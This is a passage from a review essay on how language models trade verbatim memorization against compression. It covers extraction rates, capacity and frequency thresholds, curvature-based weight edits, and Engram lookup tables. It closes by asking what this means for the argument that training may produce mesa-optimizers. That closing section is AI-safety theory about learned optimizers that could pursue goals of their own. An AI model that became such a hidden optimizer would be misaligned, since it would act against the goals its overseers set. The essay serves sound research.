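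The models stored far more about some sequences than others. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on about 65,000 sequences, the sequences with the rarest words were usually the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized sequences contained text in a language other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. Encoding such text with rules learned mainly from English would take many bits, so storing a verbatim copy saves a lot of them. The Japanese text may still follow patterns that a model trained on more Japanese would have learned.

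Extraction changed in a similar way. With 32-token prefixes, every sequence in a very small training set was extractable. As the set grew, the extraction rate fell almost to the rate for sequences the model had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that with enough deduplicated training text, every successful extraction is due to generalization. This conclusion doesn't extend to storage in general, because a model can store many bits about a sequence without being able to reproduce it exactly.

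### How the reference and threshold change the answer

The right reference is known exactly for random strings, but Morris and colleagues had to choose one for text. They used both a model of the same size trained on all the available text and an "oracle", which was the model with the lowest loss on held-out text and could be much larger.

Suppose a small model would need 260 bits to encode a passage using only its general rules, but stored details reduce this to 170. If a reference of the same size needs 250 bits, the measure gives 80 stored bits. If an oracle with better rules needs 150, the measure gives zero, although the small model has stored 90 bits of detail. The measure would also give zero if the reference had stored the passage. This could happen because both references trained on text that included the smaller models' training data.

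Part of the fall in measured storage may come from the reference models. Morris and colleagues note that with large training sets, their models predicted worse on average than the oracle. With the same-size reference, a model trained on nearly all the text is almost identical to the reference, so the measure approaches zero whatever the two have stored. Better predictions on new text are stronger evidence that general patterns replaced stored details, because they do not depend on a reference.

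Thresholds can matter as much as references. In the Wikipedia experiment, exact matching gave a higher rate for 10-token suffixes than for 50-token ones, even after subtracting false positives. Cooper and colleagues then used the probability of each suffix instead of an exact match, and set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would exceed it. This reversed the order, with calibrated rates of 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones.

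The prior-aware results were less sensitive to the threshold n. For 4-token suffixes, Tiwari and colleagues could reduce n by up to half without much change in the number that passed. For 50-token suffixes, between 4 and 29 of about 5,000 sampled sequences passed at every value they tried. But they chose n using a short list of stock sentences, and the threshold does not guarantee any particular false positive rate.

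## Judging whether memorization that grows with model size fits strong compression

The total amount that models memorize cannot show how strongly training favours short descriptions, because a good compressor and an indiscriminate learner both store more when they have more room. In the Zipf example, a learner that fills its capacity with randomly chosen items stores the same number of items as the best model. But with two million bits of capacity, the random selection leaves a data part of about 251 million bits, while the best selection leaves 38.6 million.

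In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported that memorization grew steadily with model size in one family of models. Chen and colleagues have since given 20 models from six families 32 tokens of training text and counted how often each model produced the next 32 exactly. Within families, this rate rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Between families, it differed by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and OLMo1 had the lowest rates. OLMo3 models had lower rates than OLMo2 models of the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo3's larger training set.

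Five observations would help to tell the two kinds of learner apart:

| Observation | Compressor with limited capacity | Indiscriminate learner |
|---|---|---|
| Order of storage | Frequent items first | Little relation to frequency |
| Effect of a larger model | Lowers the frequency an item needs | Adds items of every frequency |
| Effect of adding other training text | Crowds out the least valuable items | Crowds out items regardless of value |
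| Too little room for all the data | Rules replace stored items | Keeps whichever copies fit |
| Items seen once, while capacity is scarce | Left out | Stored as readily as others |

When capacity is scarce, a network that minimizes only its loss should also behave like the compressor, because storing the same data gives the lowest loss. These tests can therefore rule out indiscriminate storage, but they cannot show a preference for short models beyond what limited capacity forces. Testing for that preference requires networks with spare capacity.

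### Storage in order of frequency

Random strings give the cleanest test of the order in which models memorize data. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits each. The string of rank k appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, and they counted it as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. The models memorized the strings approximately in order of rank, starting with the most frequent. The highest rank they memorized grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which corresponds to storing roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

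Real text shows a similar but less regular pattern. Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of extracting a sequence rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of times it occurs in the training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) let three models write with no prompt or after a single common word, then searched the full training collections for matches. In three of four pairings of model and collection, the amount of training text the models reproduced this way roughly matched or exceeded the amount they reproduced when continuing real training documents. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

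Chen and colleagues also found that memorized sequences tend to have higher frequencies, although some rare sequences were memorized and some frequent ones were not. But they measured frequency by averaging the frequencies of a sequence's tokens, which is weak evidence of how often the whole sequence occurred.

The model does memorize frequent items first, but this is a weak test of strong compression, because gradient descent has another chance to store an item each time it appears. The frequency cutoff that remains late in training is more informative, because it shows which items the model leaves out.

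### A frequency threshold that falls with size

In the random-string experiment, the cutoff rank grew in proportion to model size, and a string's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. A model with ten times as many parameters could therefore store strings a tenth as frequent, as in the Zipf example. With the invented biographies of Gu and colleagues, a model ten times as large could store biographies one fourteenth as frequent.

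Gu and colleagues also looked for a threshold in released models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using about 14,000 factual questions. They could not count how often each fact appeared in training, so they used the monthly views of the related Wikipedia article instead. For each model, they found the number of monthly views above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. On logarithmic scales, this threshold generally fell in a straight line as models within a family grew, but the slope differed between families.

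The evidence on verbatim text is less direct. Chen and colleagues compared models in the same family trained on the same amount of text, and found that the average frequency of memorized sequences was lower for larger models. Free text (ordinary prose) also made up a larger share of what larger models memorized, while structured text such as code made up a smaller share. The share of free text rose from 5.5% in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to 8.6% in the one with 12 billion, and from 21.9% in the OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters to 28.1% in the one with 13 billion.

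A falling threshold could explain this shift if prose passages recur less often than boilerplate code. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that larger models memorize more prose because they understand language better. Their test does not distinguish text a model has stored from text it can predict, so some of the increase may come from better prediction, as we would expect from the prior-aware results.

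The threshold test thus favours selective storage, most clearly for random strings and facts.

### Competition for capacity

If stored items did not compete with other text, halving their share of the training data would double the training needed to learn them, because the model would then see each one equally often. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 biographies. The pattern held when biographies made up more than about 40% of the data. Below that, the required training grew at least exponentially with the inverse of their share. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

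They then added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies, keeping the biographies' total share of training at 10%. When the added entries amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. The short entries let each fact appear more often in the same amount of text, which should matter if facts compete by frequency.

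Huang and colleagues observed the competition in the gradient updates. They inserted 100 examples of a new comparison task every 100 batches and compared the updates from other text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. In a 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation nearly as large. In a billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001, so the other text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

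Repeated text can be hard for a model to retain when it competes with other training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how updates from other data affected memorized sequences in the Pythia models. These updates kept pushing the model away from sequences that occurred more than five times, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. The updates mostly left memorized sequences with five or fewer occurrences undisturbed.

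Items therefore do compete for the model's capacity, and which facts it stores depends closely on how often they appear. Frequency alone has a harder time explaining the rare sequences that are memorized anyway. An item can apparently stay memorized because few other updates change the weights that store it, even if using those weights for something else would have saved more bits.

### Rules and copies when capacity is short or plentiful

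Morris and colleagues found that models predicted new text better once the training set exceeded their capacity, which suggests that general patterns replace stored details. Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the rule is known. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye trained small Transformers to divide numbers in an arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p. They trained the networks on half of all possible questions and used the other half to test whether they had learned the rule.

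For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 answers, and storing that many random answers would take about 43,300 bits. These networks held about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the answers would take roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that answered both training and test questions almost perfectly had slightly fewer. By this estimate, they lacked room for a full table of answers and must have used a shorter description.

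Networks with somewhat more capacity than they needed to store the table also learned the rule without memorizing the answers first, so limited capacity cannot explain why they didn't memorize. Larger networks, however, memorized the training answers first and learned the rule later, a pattern known as grokking.

Song and Ye attribute the change to speed. They measured how long each network took to learn the rule and, separately, how long it took to memorize the same number of random answers. As networks grew, memorization initially sped up more than rule learning. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorization became faster than rule learning had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. However, grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

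Larger primes give more answers to memorize, which slows memorization. Song and Ye predicted from their fitted curves that above p ≈ 168 no network of any size would consistently memorize first. They found none that did at p = 193, 197 or 199, but found five at primes between 173 and 191. More data thus favoured learning the rule, as description length also predicts, but the experiments suggest that learning speed was the reason. If training directly selected the shorter description, the larger networks would not be expected to memorize first.

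Language models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text provide another test with plentiful capacity. Hernandez and colleagues studied repeated data in 2022, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, later measured the harm from repetition across several model sizes. Repeated text still helped the models, but it also caused overfitting, in which fitting the training text worsens predictions on other text. The overfitting penalty grew more than proportionally with both the number of repetitions and the ratio of model capacity to unique text.

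We would expect memorization to grow with model size if training uses spare capacity for details that do not recur in new text. If training strongly favored short models, much of that capacity would stay unused. Models do learn rules instead of storing copies when they lack room for the copies, but the repeated-data result is evidence against strong compression pressure when they have room.

### Text seen once or a few times

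In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) controlled how often models saw particular book passages. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, mostly web text. The books included groups of 500 passages that appeared between 1 and 128 times. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the largest model could hold only about a third of a bit per training token, so capacity was scarce.

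The table compares how well two of the models reproduced the next 500 tokens of a passage after a 500-token prompt. The overlap score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the output and the true text, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the true text. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. Bits per token, the average code length, is the base-2 logarithm of each model's reported perplexity.

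| Times seen | Overlap, 1 billion | Overlap, 8 billion | Bits per token, 1 billion | Bits per token, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 4.70 | 4.01 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 3.67 | 1.78 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With a 50-token prompt, no model reproduced 50 or more tokens exactly from a passage it had been trained on fewer than eight times. After eight exposures, only the largest model did so, for two passages. After 128 exposures, that model reproduced 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of the 500 passages.

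The bits per token show that the models stored much more than they could reproduce verbatim. Increasing exposures from one to eight shortened the largest model's code for a 500-token continuation by about 1,100 bits but barely changed the overlap score. The passages seen once show no sign of verbatim storage, but we cannot tell how many bits a single exposure stored without the code length for comparable unseen passages.

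von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, also found little extraction at low repetition counts in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 103 billion tokens. The random-string experiment can't settle the matter, because at its batch size and training length even the rarest string would appear about 40 times in the 12-layer models' training.

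The main opposing evidence comes from Eichin and colleagues, who studied memorized sequences that occurred at most five times in Pythia's training data. They had removed code and sequences with repeating patterns, so the simplest kinds of predictable text do not explain these cases. But they studied only 32 such sequences per model, chosen because the model had memorized them, so the sample does not show how common these cases are. Some sequences may also have had near-duplicates, or been predictable enough that the model could complete them by storing only a few bits.

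On this test, the controlled experiments favour selective storage. The Pythia cases show that the selection is imperfect.

### Faster storage in larger models

Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models also memorize a string after fewer presentations. Greater capacity explains why a model can eventually hold more strings, but not why each update should store more of a string. They attribute the faster memorization to practice, an effect they call meta-memorization. In their 12-layer models, a string ten times rarer than another needed about a fifth as many presentations. Models tend to memorize rare strings later in training, after practising on the common ones.

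To test this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation. Improvement with practice followed the same curve at every model size, but extended to rarer strings in larger models.

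Song and Ye offer a different explanation. In their networks, the time needed to memorize random answers depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. The number of passes over the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f).

Answers that fill half the capacity would take about 3,100 passes, and answers that fill a tenth would take about 37. A larger network needs fewer passes because the same data fill less of its capacity. This can't explain why a model of fixed size speeds up during training, as Nguyen and colleagues observed, so both effects may contribute. Eichin and colleagues, by contrast, report that larger Pythia models did not memorize faster but forgot less.

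Faster memorization is a second way larger models can store more, even if training favours short descriptions just as strongly. It also makes thresholds measured in exposures harder to interpret, because a small model that fails to store a passage after eight exposures may lack capacity or may just need more exposures. Gu and colleagues' small model recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures, which is much stronger evidence of limited capacity.

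### How the training objective changes recall

Models of the same size can also differ in recall because they train on different objectives. For *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using a loss that omits some tokens. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones, so the loss omits the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. Storing an omitted token therefore doesn't lower the training loss on that token, however often the passage occurs.

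They inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times. At every exposure count, both models' overlap scores stayed near 0.18, the score for unrelated text. The 8-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss scored 0.97 at 128 exposures.

That contrast probably overstates the effect of the omitted tokens. The Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as Xu and colleagues used, so 128 copies made up a much smaller share of the text. The models may also have stored some of the text despite low recall, since a few gaps can prevent a model from reproducing a passage it has mostly stored.

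Only 22 of 10,672 passages had an overlap of 0.7 or more. All came from famous works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, that also appeared elsewhere in the training data in slightly different forms. A changed line break can move the gaps, so the model eventually trains on tokens in one version that were skipped in another. These works also appear unusually often, which would favour storing them under any loss.

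Von Arx and Dieudonné made a better-controlled comparison by training two models of the same size on the same sources, one to predict text from left to right and the other to fill in missing middle sections. The two performed almost equally well on standard benchmarks. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the left-to-right model assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to 3,279 of the tested 32-token passages, and the fill-in model did so for 2,230. As repetitions increased, the left-to-right model's recall levelled off, while the fill-in model's recall rose roughly in a straight line and was slightly higher at 128 repetitions. A difference in recall between two models therefore need not reflect a difference in compression pressure.

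### The falling price of a bit

The threshold results weaken the objection about memorization, but they also support a better version of it. When the frequency threshold falls and the training text stays the same, the saving needed to justify storing a bit falls in proportion.

Suppose a 300-bit rule would replace 400 bits of stored copies, freeing 100 bits of capacity. If each freed bit can shorten the data part by 100 bits, the model can save 10,000 bits there. If each can shorten it by only 10 bits, the saving falls to 1,000, and once capacity is plentiful it is almost nothing. Someone could therefore accept that models store items selectively and still argue that larger models gain less from replacing copies with rules.

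That argument applies most directly when the model grows but the text does not, as in many comparisons within a model family. If both become ten times as large and the text keeps the same proportions, each item occurs ten times as often. The price then stays the same under the random-string result and falls by about 30% under the biography result.

Large models can therefore have less capacity relative to their data than small ones. At 3.6 bits per parameter, OLMo 3 32B could hold about 115 billion bits. It trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so it has room for 0.02 bits per token, compared with a third of a bit in Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. Limited capacity should still put considerable pressure on such a model to store information selectively.

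## Looking inside networks for separate rules and stored items

A two-part code stores its rules and exceptions separately, so deleting the exceptions shows what the rules alone would predict. An ordinary network has no such division built in, and any weight could serve both a rule and a stored item, but training might still produce something like it. If so, the weights behind a general rule should affect predictions on many inputs, while the weights that store one telephone number should affect only predictions of that number. Removing the narrowly used weights should then erase stored copies and leave the rules working.

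### Curvature as a measure of how widely a weight is used

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this idea by measuring how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. Suppose someone changes a trained network's weights by a small amount t in some direction, meaning a fixed combination of changes to many weights. Near a minimum, the loss rises by about

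½ c t²,

where c is the curvature in that direction. A high curvature means that even a small change does a lot of damage.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorized item is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights stops the network from reproducing the item. Merullo and colleagues point out that this pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 training items. One direction in weight space is used for all of them and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is 1. Another direction stores a single item and has a curvature of 100 on that item and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.01, a hundredth of the shared direction's.

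Average curvature therefore grows with the number of inputs that use a direction and how much each input depends on it. The value of storing an item in a two-part code similarly grows with how often the item occurs and how many bits are saved each time.

Nobody can compute the curvature of a large network exactly. A matrix of 10 million weights has 10¹⁴ pairs of weights, and the calculation needs a number for each pair. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, in four steps:

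1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record, for each weight matrix W, the signals a that enter it and the gradients g at its output.
2. Average these into two smaller matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Find the main input patterns v_j in A, with strengths μ_j, and the main output patterns u_i in G, with strengths λ_i.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of components C_ij u_i v_jᵀ. Each component responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern, and λ_i μ_j estimates its average curvature.
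4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this edit to OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model with public training data. They changed only two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token position separately.

### What the edit removed

The edit had very different effects on different tasks.

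| Task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | School word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | Trivia questions: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Facts from a supplied text | 93–99% | Trivia questions with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |

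On the two trivia tests, the edited model kept about 95% of its accuracy when it had the relevant article to read and 83% when it had to rely on memory. This is the clearest evidence that the edit damaged stored facts more than the ability to understand a question and find its answer.

Ranking the components does not require a list of memorized passages, although Merullo and colleagues used such passages to choose which layers to edit. They also tested the edited model on famous quotations they had not used for that choice, and its exact recall of these fell to 16.1%. A rival method, trained on examples of text to forget, suppressed similar training passages about as well but left 60% of the quotations intact. Many different stored items thus seem to depend on the same low-curvature part of the weights.

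Measuring only exact recall may exaggerate the loss, but only 8.8% of the training passages still matched on at least three quarters of their tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the information entirely, and they expect further training could restore some of it. The edit also lengthened the code for ordinary text by about 0.26 bits per token, so the discarded components had helped predict that text too.

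One example resembles a two-part code with its exception list removed. A memorized passage listed web-page tags, with "This is heading 5", "This is heading 6" and then a definition of the tag for italic text. The edited model had lost the line about italic text and continued the pattern with "This is heading 7".

Image classifiers gave a cleaner result, because Merullo and colleagues could control what the network had to memorize. They trained one with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, it gave 81.6% of those images their random labels and 10.5% their true ones. The edit reduced the first figure to 3.5% and raised the second to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a classifier trained without random labels. The network evidently still contained the general rule, and the stored labels had been overriding it.

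Merullo and colleagues trained image classifiers with weight decay strengths from 0.05 to 0.6. Stronger decay typically made the high-curvature and low-curvature components differ more in how they responded to memorized and ordinary images. This suggests that a penalty on weights can influence how a network divides functions among its components. But weight decay does not measure description length, and the comparison measured how strongly the components responded, not how many bits they stored.

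### Widely used copies and rarely used rules

Curvature distinguishes broad use from narrow use, which is not quite the same as distinguishing rules from copies. The edited model still correctly completed the opening of the US Constitution, which no general rule generates, but it failed to continue a well-known couplet from *Macbeth*. A passage that appears in many documents can have high average curvature, just as it can be included in the model part of a short code.

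Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and sorted them by frequency, though only approximately, because they used figures from an earlier model with different training data. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. These results agree with the evidence that frequency governs storage, but they follow partly from the method, because a fact that few inputs depend on will have a low average curvature wherever the network stores it.

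Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the account with exact calculations on small networks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network classified real images almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, performance on the two sets rose together as they restored directions, so this method did not separate them there.

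The data used to measure curvature also mattered. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real training images wrong labels. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images alone, the top directions across the whole network mainly served the true task. When they included the wrongly labelled images, the top directions mixed the true task with the wrong labels. A network can therefore separate rules from stored items in some layers but not others, and a particular measurement may miss the separation.

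They also trained small Transformers on number puzzles. Each prompt gives several pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule and asks for the next answer. The training data used a fixed set of rules. The networks first got better at puzzles with new rules, then got worse as they memorized the fixed set. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance, so memorizing had hidden a general ability without destroying it, as with the image classifiers. The same edit to an attention layer, which moves information between positions, only made performance worse.

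### Why arithmetic depends on narrow directions

The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, even though addition has a short rule and a strong compressor would not keep a list of sums. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It also lost about a third of its accuracy on the mathematics part of a university-level test, but none on the computer science part.

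Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations: the model may have memorized individual arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with directions that little else uses. Only memorization would clearly be evidence against strong compression pressure.

Lack of space doesn't rule out the first explanation. There are 8,100 ways to add 2 two-digit numbers, and a table of all the answers takes about 61,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would fill about 17,000 of a model's 7 billion parameters.

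Circuit tracing provides direct evidence about the procedure. It breaks a network's activity down into interpretable components called features and follows how they influence one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. As *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarizes the result, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer and another produces its exact last digit.

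*Circuit Tracing*, a review of the companion paper on methods, describes the features involved in adding 36 and 59. Some respond to properties of the two inputs, some act like entries in a lookup table, and some represent properties of the sum. A reviewer of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one of the lookup-table features, which responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If another pathway estimates the sum at around 92, combining the two results gives 95.

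A table of last digits has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and takes 332 bits, whereas a full table of sums for three-digit numbers would need nearly 9 million bits. The digit table also works for numbers of any length. An ideal compressor might replace it with a rule, but that could save at most 332 bits. Because this kind of table is part of a general procedure, finding one inside a network is not evidence that the network has memorized its answers.

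Other studies disagree about how tidy the procedure is. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, confirms their role by intervening on them, and describes two rival accounts. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which single neurons respond to simple conditions such as the result being divisible by 5. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models represent numbers on a helix and add them as one adds angles on a clock. If each step between digits is 36 degrees, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. This method needs no table. A bag of heuristics would take more bits to describe than the clock, but nobody has measured the description length of either in a trained model.

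Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a procedure. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it used. A lookup table of every sum would need about a trillion entries. They then copied the network's weights into a larger network and trained the larger one mostly on subtraction. It used the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction.

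The circuit evidence favours the second explanation for the damage in OLMo-2. If one token in 1,000 required addition (an invented figure) and one addition in 100 involved a particular pair of last digits, the table entry for that pair would matter for one token in 100,000, or about 200 of the 20 million that Merullo and colleagues used to measure curvature. By that measure, the entry would look much like a stored fact. Bernstein and colleagues found a related effect in a simple linear model, where a useful feature whose signal is too weak can't be distinguished from memorized noise, and an edit that removes one also removes the other.

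This remains an inference from one model to another, because the researchers traced the circuits in Claude and made the edit in OLMo-2. The edited model's mistakes could help settle it. If the edit erased individual sums, the errors should be scattered, but if it erased entries in a digit table, the errors should tend to cluster in sums that share a pair of digits.

### Giving a network its own lookup table

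Researchers can also study the division by building it into a model and testing whether it helps. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek added a lookup table called Engram to a language model. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into addresses in this large table of learned vectors. The model multiplies the retrieved information by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the information fits the context, and adds the result to its internal state. A name such as "Alexander the Great" raises the gate's value.

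The rest of the model is a mixture of experts, a network with many alternative blocks of weights that uses only a few of them for each token. Most of its parameters are therefore idle at any moment. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant while varying how they divided the idle parameters between the experts and the table.

The loss followed a U-shaped curve. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 when about a fifth of the idle parameters went to the table. That drop is about 0.02 bits per token. A smaller model also did best with 20% to 25% in the table. Beyond that the loss rose again, because a table can't replace computation that depends on the wider context. At the bottom of the curve, one more parameter lowers the loss about as much in the table as in the experts. The same balance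 holds in a two-part code that makes the best use of limited capacity.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a 5.7-billion-parameter table and compared it with a model of the same size that had only experts.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about little-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
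| Varied hard reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The largest gain in the table is in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which an ordinary model uses partly to assemble familiar phrases. They cite a model that needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the model with the lookup table, the internal state at the fifth layer most resembled the state at roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it, which suggests that later layers had more capacity for other work.

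With the table switched off, the trained model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had learned to rely on the table, so removing it abruptly may exaggerate the damage. The experts-only model answered nearly as many trivia questions without a table, so its experts must have stored most of the same facts. Engram shows that a separate table helps a network and that training will move facts into one, but not that an ordinary network keeps its facts separate. The gain from adding a table suggests that ordinary networks separate them imperfectly.

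*User as Engram* (2026) describes the same conflict when developers teach a model facts about an individual user. The usual method stores these facts by adjusting shared weights, which weakens the model's reasoning on every query. Writing each fact into the table instead limits the damage to the address that holds that fact.

### What later tables store

In September 2026, DeepSeek released a much larger model with an Engram table. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in the table, just over a quarter of the total (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the whole table to zero, and accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed, but most had the wrong facts.

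They also examined which entries mattered. When the model processed a question about the author of *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel, the gate was about 0.04 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the parts of "Pianoplayers". The table below covers lookups of two-token phrases in an early layer, over 4,000 such questions. Importance estimates how much an error in the stored entry would affect the layer's output.

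| Occurrences of the entry in a 115-million-token sample | Share of lookups | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 32% | 3.8% |
| None | 14% | 23% |

The main network evidently needs little help from the table for common phrases but relies on it for rare names. When Chen, Li and colleagues stored the table at about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular. This is close to the division in a two-part code, since the table holds much of what the main network cannot predict.

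Some later designs let stored items share structure. *FactorEngram* (2026) builds its entries from a common set of components. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several slots and lets the context choose between them, so that "python" can retrieve different information in texts about programming and snakes. An ordinary table with one entry per token reduced a small model's code length on new text from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte, but doubled the number of parameters. With the same number of parameters, context-dependent slots reduced it to 0.8621, and sharing slots between similar tokens such as "cat" and "cats" reduced it to 0.8611. Most of the benefit came from having a table, but merging near-duplicates saved a little more, as it did for the Hopfield networks that stored noisy digits.

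Training can also leave a table almost unused. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models with Engram-style tables. By the end of pretraining, the average gate value was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 everywhere, and one of the models performed very slightly better with its table removed. One suggested reason is that common and rare phrases had to share rows, since each table had about 1.7 million rows for 805 billion tokens of text.

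Crowding is unlikely to be the whole reason. By a rough count, each row in DeepSeek's table served more tokens during training than a row in Metis did, yet DeepSeek's model came to depend on its table. The closed gates also don't show that the Metis models stored fewer facts, since these models could have stored facts in their ordinary weights, as the experts-only model did.

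## Working out what stored data change in the argument for mesa-optimizers

The objection about memorization challenges one step of a longer argument. In a passage headed "Compression of complex policies", Hubinger and colleagues reason roughly as follows, where a policy is whatever determines a model's output for each input:

1. Some tasks require a very complex policy.
2. Base optimizers generally favour learned algorithms of low complexity.
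3. All else being equal, training therefore favours a compressed version of the policy.
4. One way to compress a policy is to use general features of the task instead of storing the correct output for each input.
5. A mesa-optimizer does this, because it holds instructions for finding good outputs instead of the outputs themselves.
6. Training may therefore produce a mesa-optimizer.

The objection targets premise 2. The presence of copies alone can't support it, because Hubinger and colleagues already grant that a classifier trained on random noise would gain little from compression. They expect the effect to be strongest in tasks such as chess and Go, where positions vary enormously but one strategy, a search guided by rules of thumb, works in all of them.

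Premise 2 rests on the three sources of simplicity bias introduced at the start: explicit penalties, implicit bias and limited capacity. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues list all three in the version of the text they posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They count design constraints, such as reusing the same weights in several places, among the explicit penalties. Memorization that grows with model size is mainly evidence about limited capacity, since the other two sources could operate in a network of any size.

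A larger model may have less need to compress its policy but more ability to run a search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a larger model can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to be able to find a mesa-optimizer if something favours one.

### The maze with a million bits of stored data

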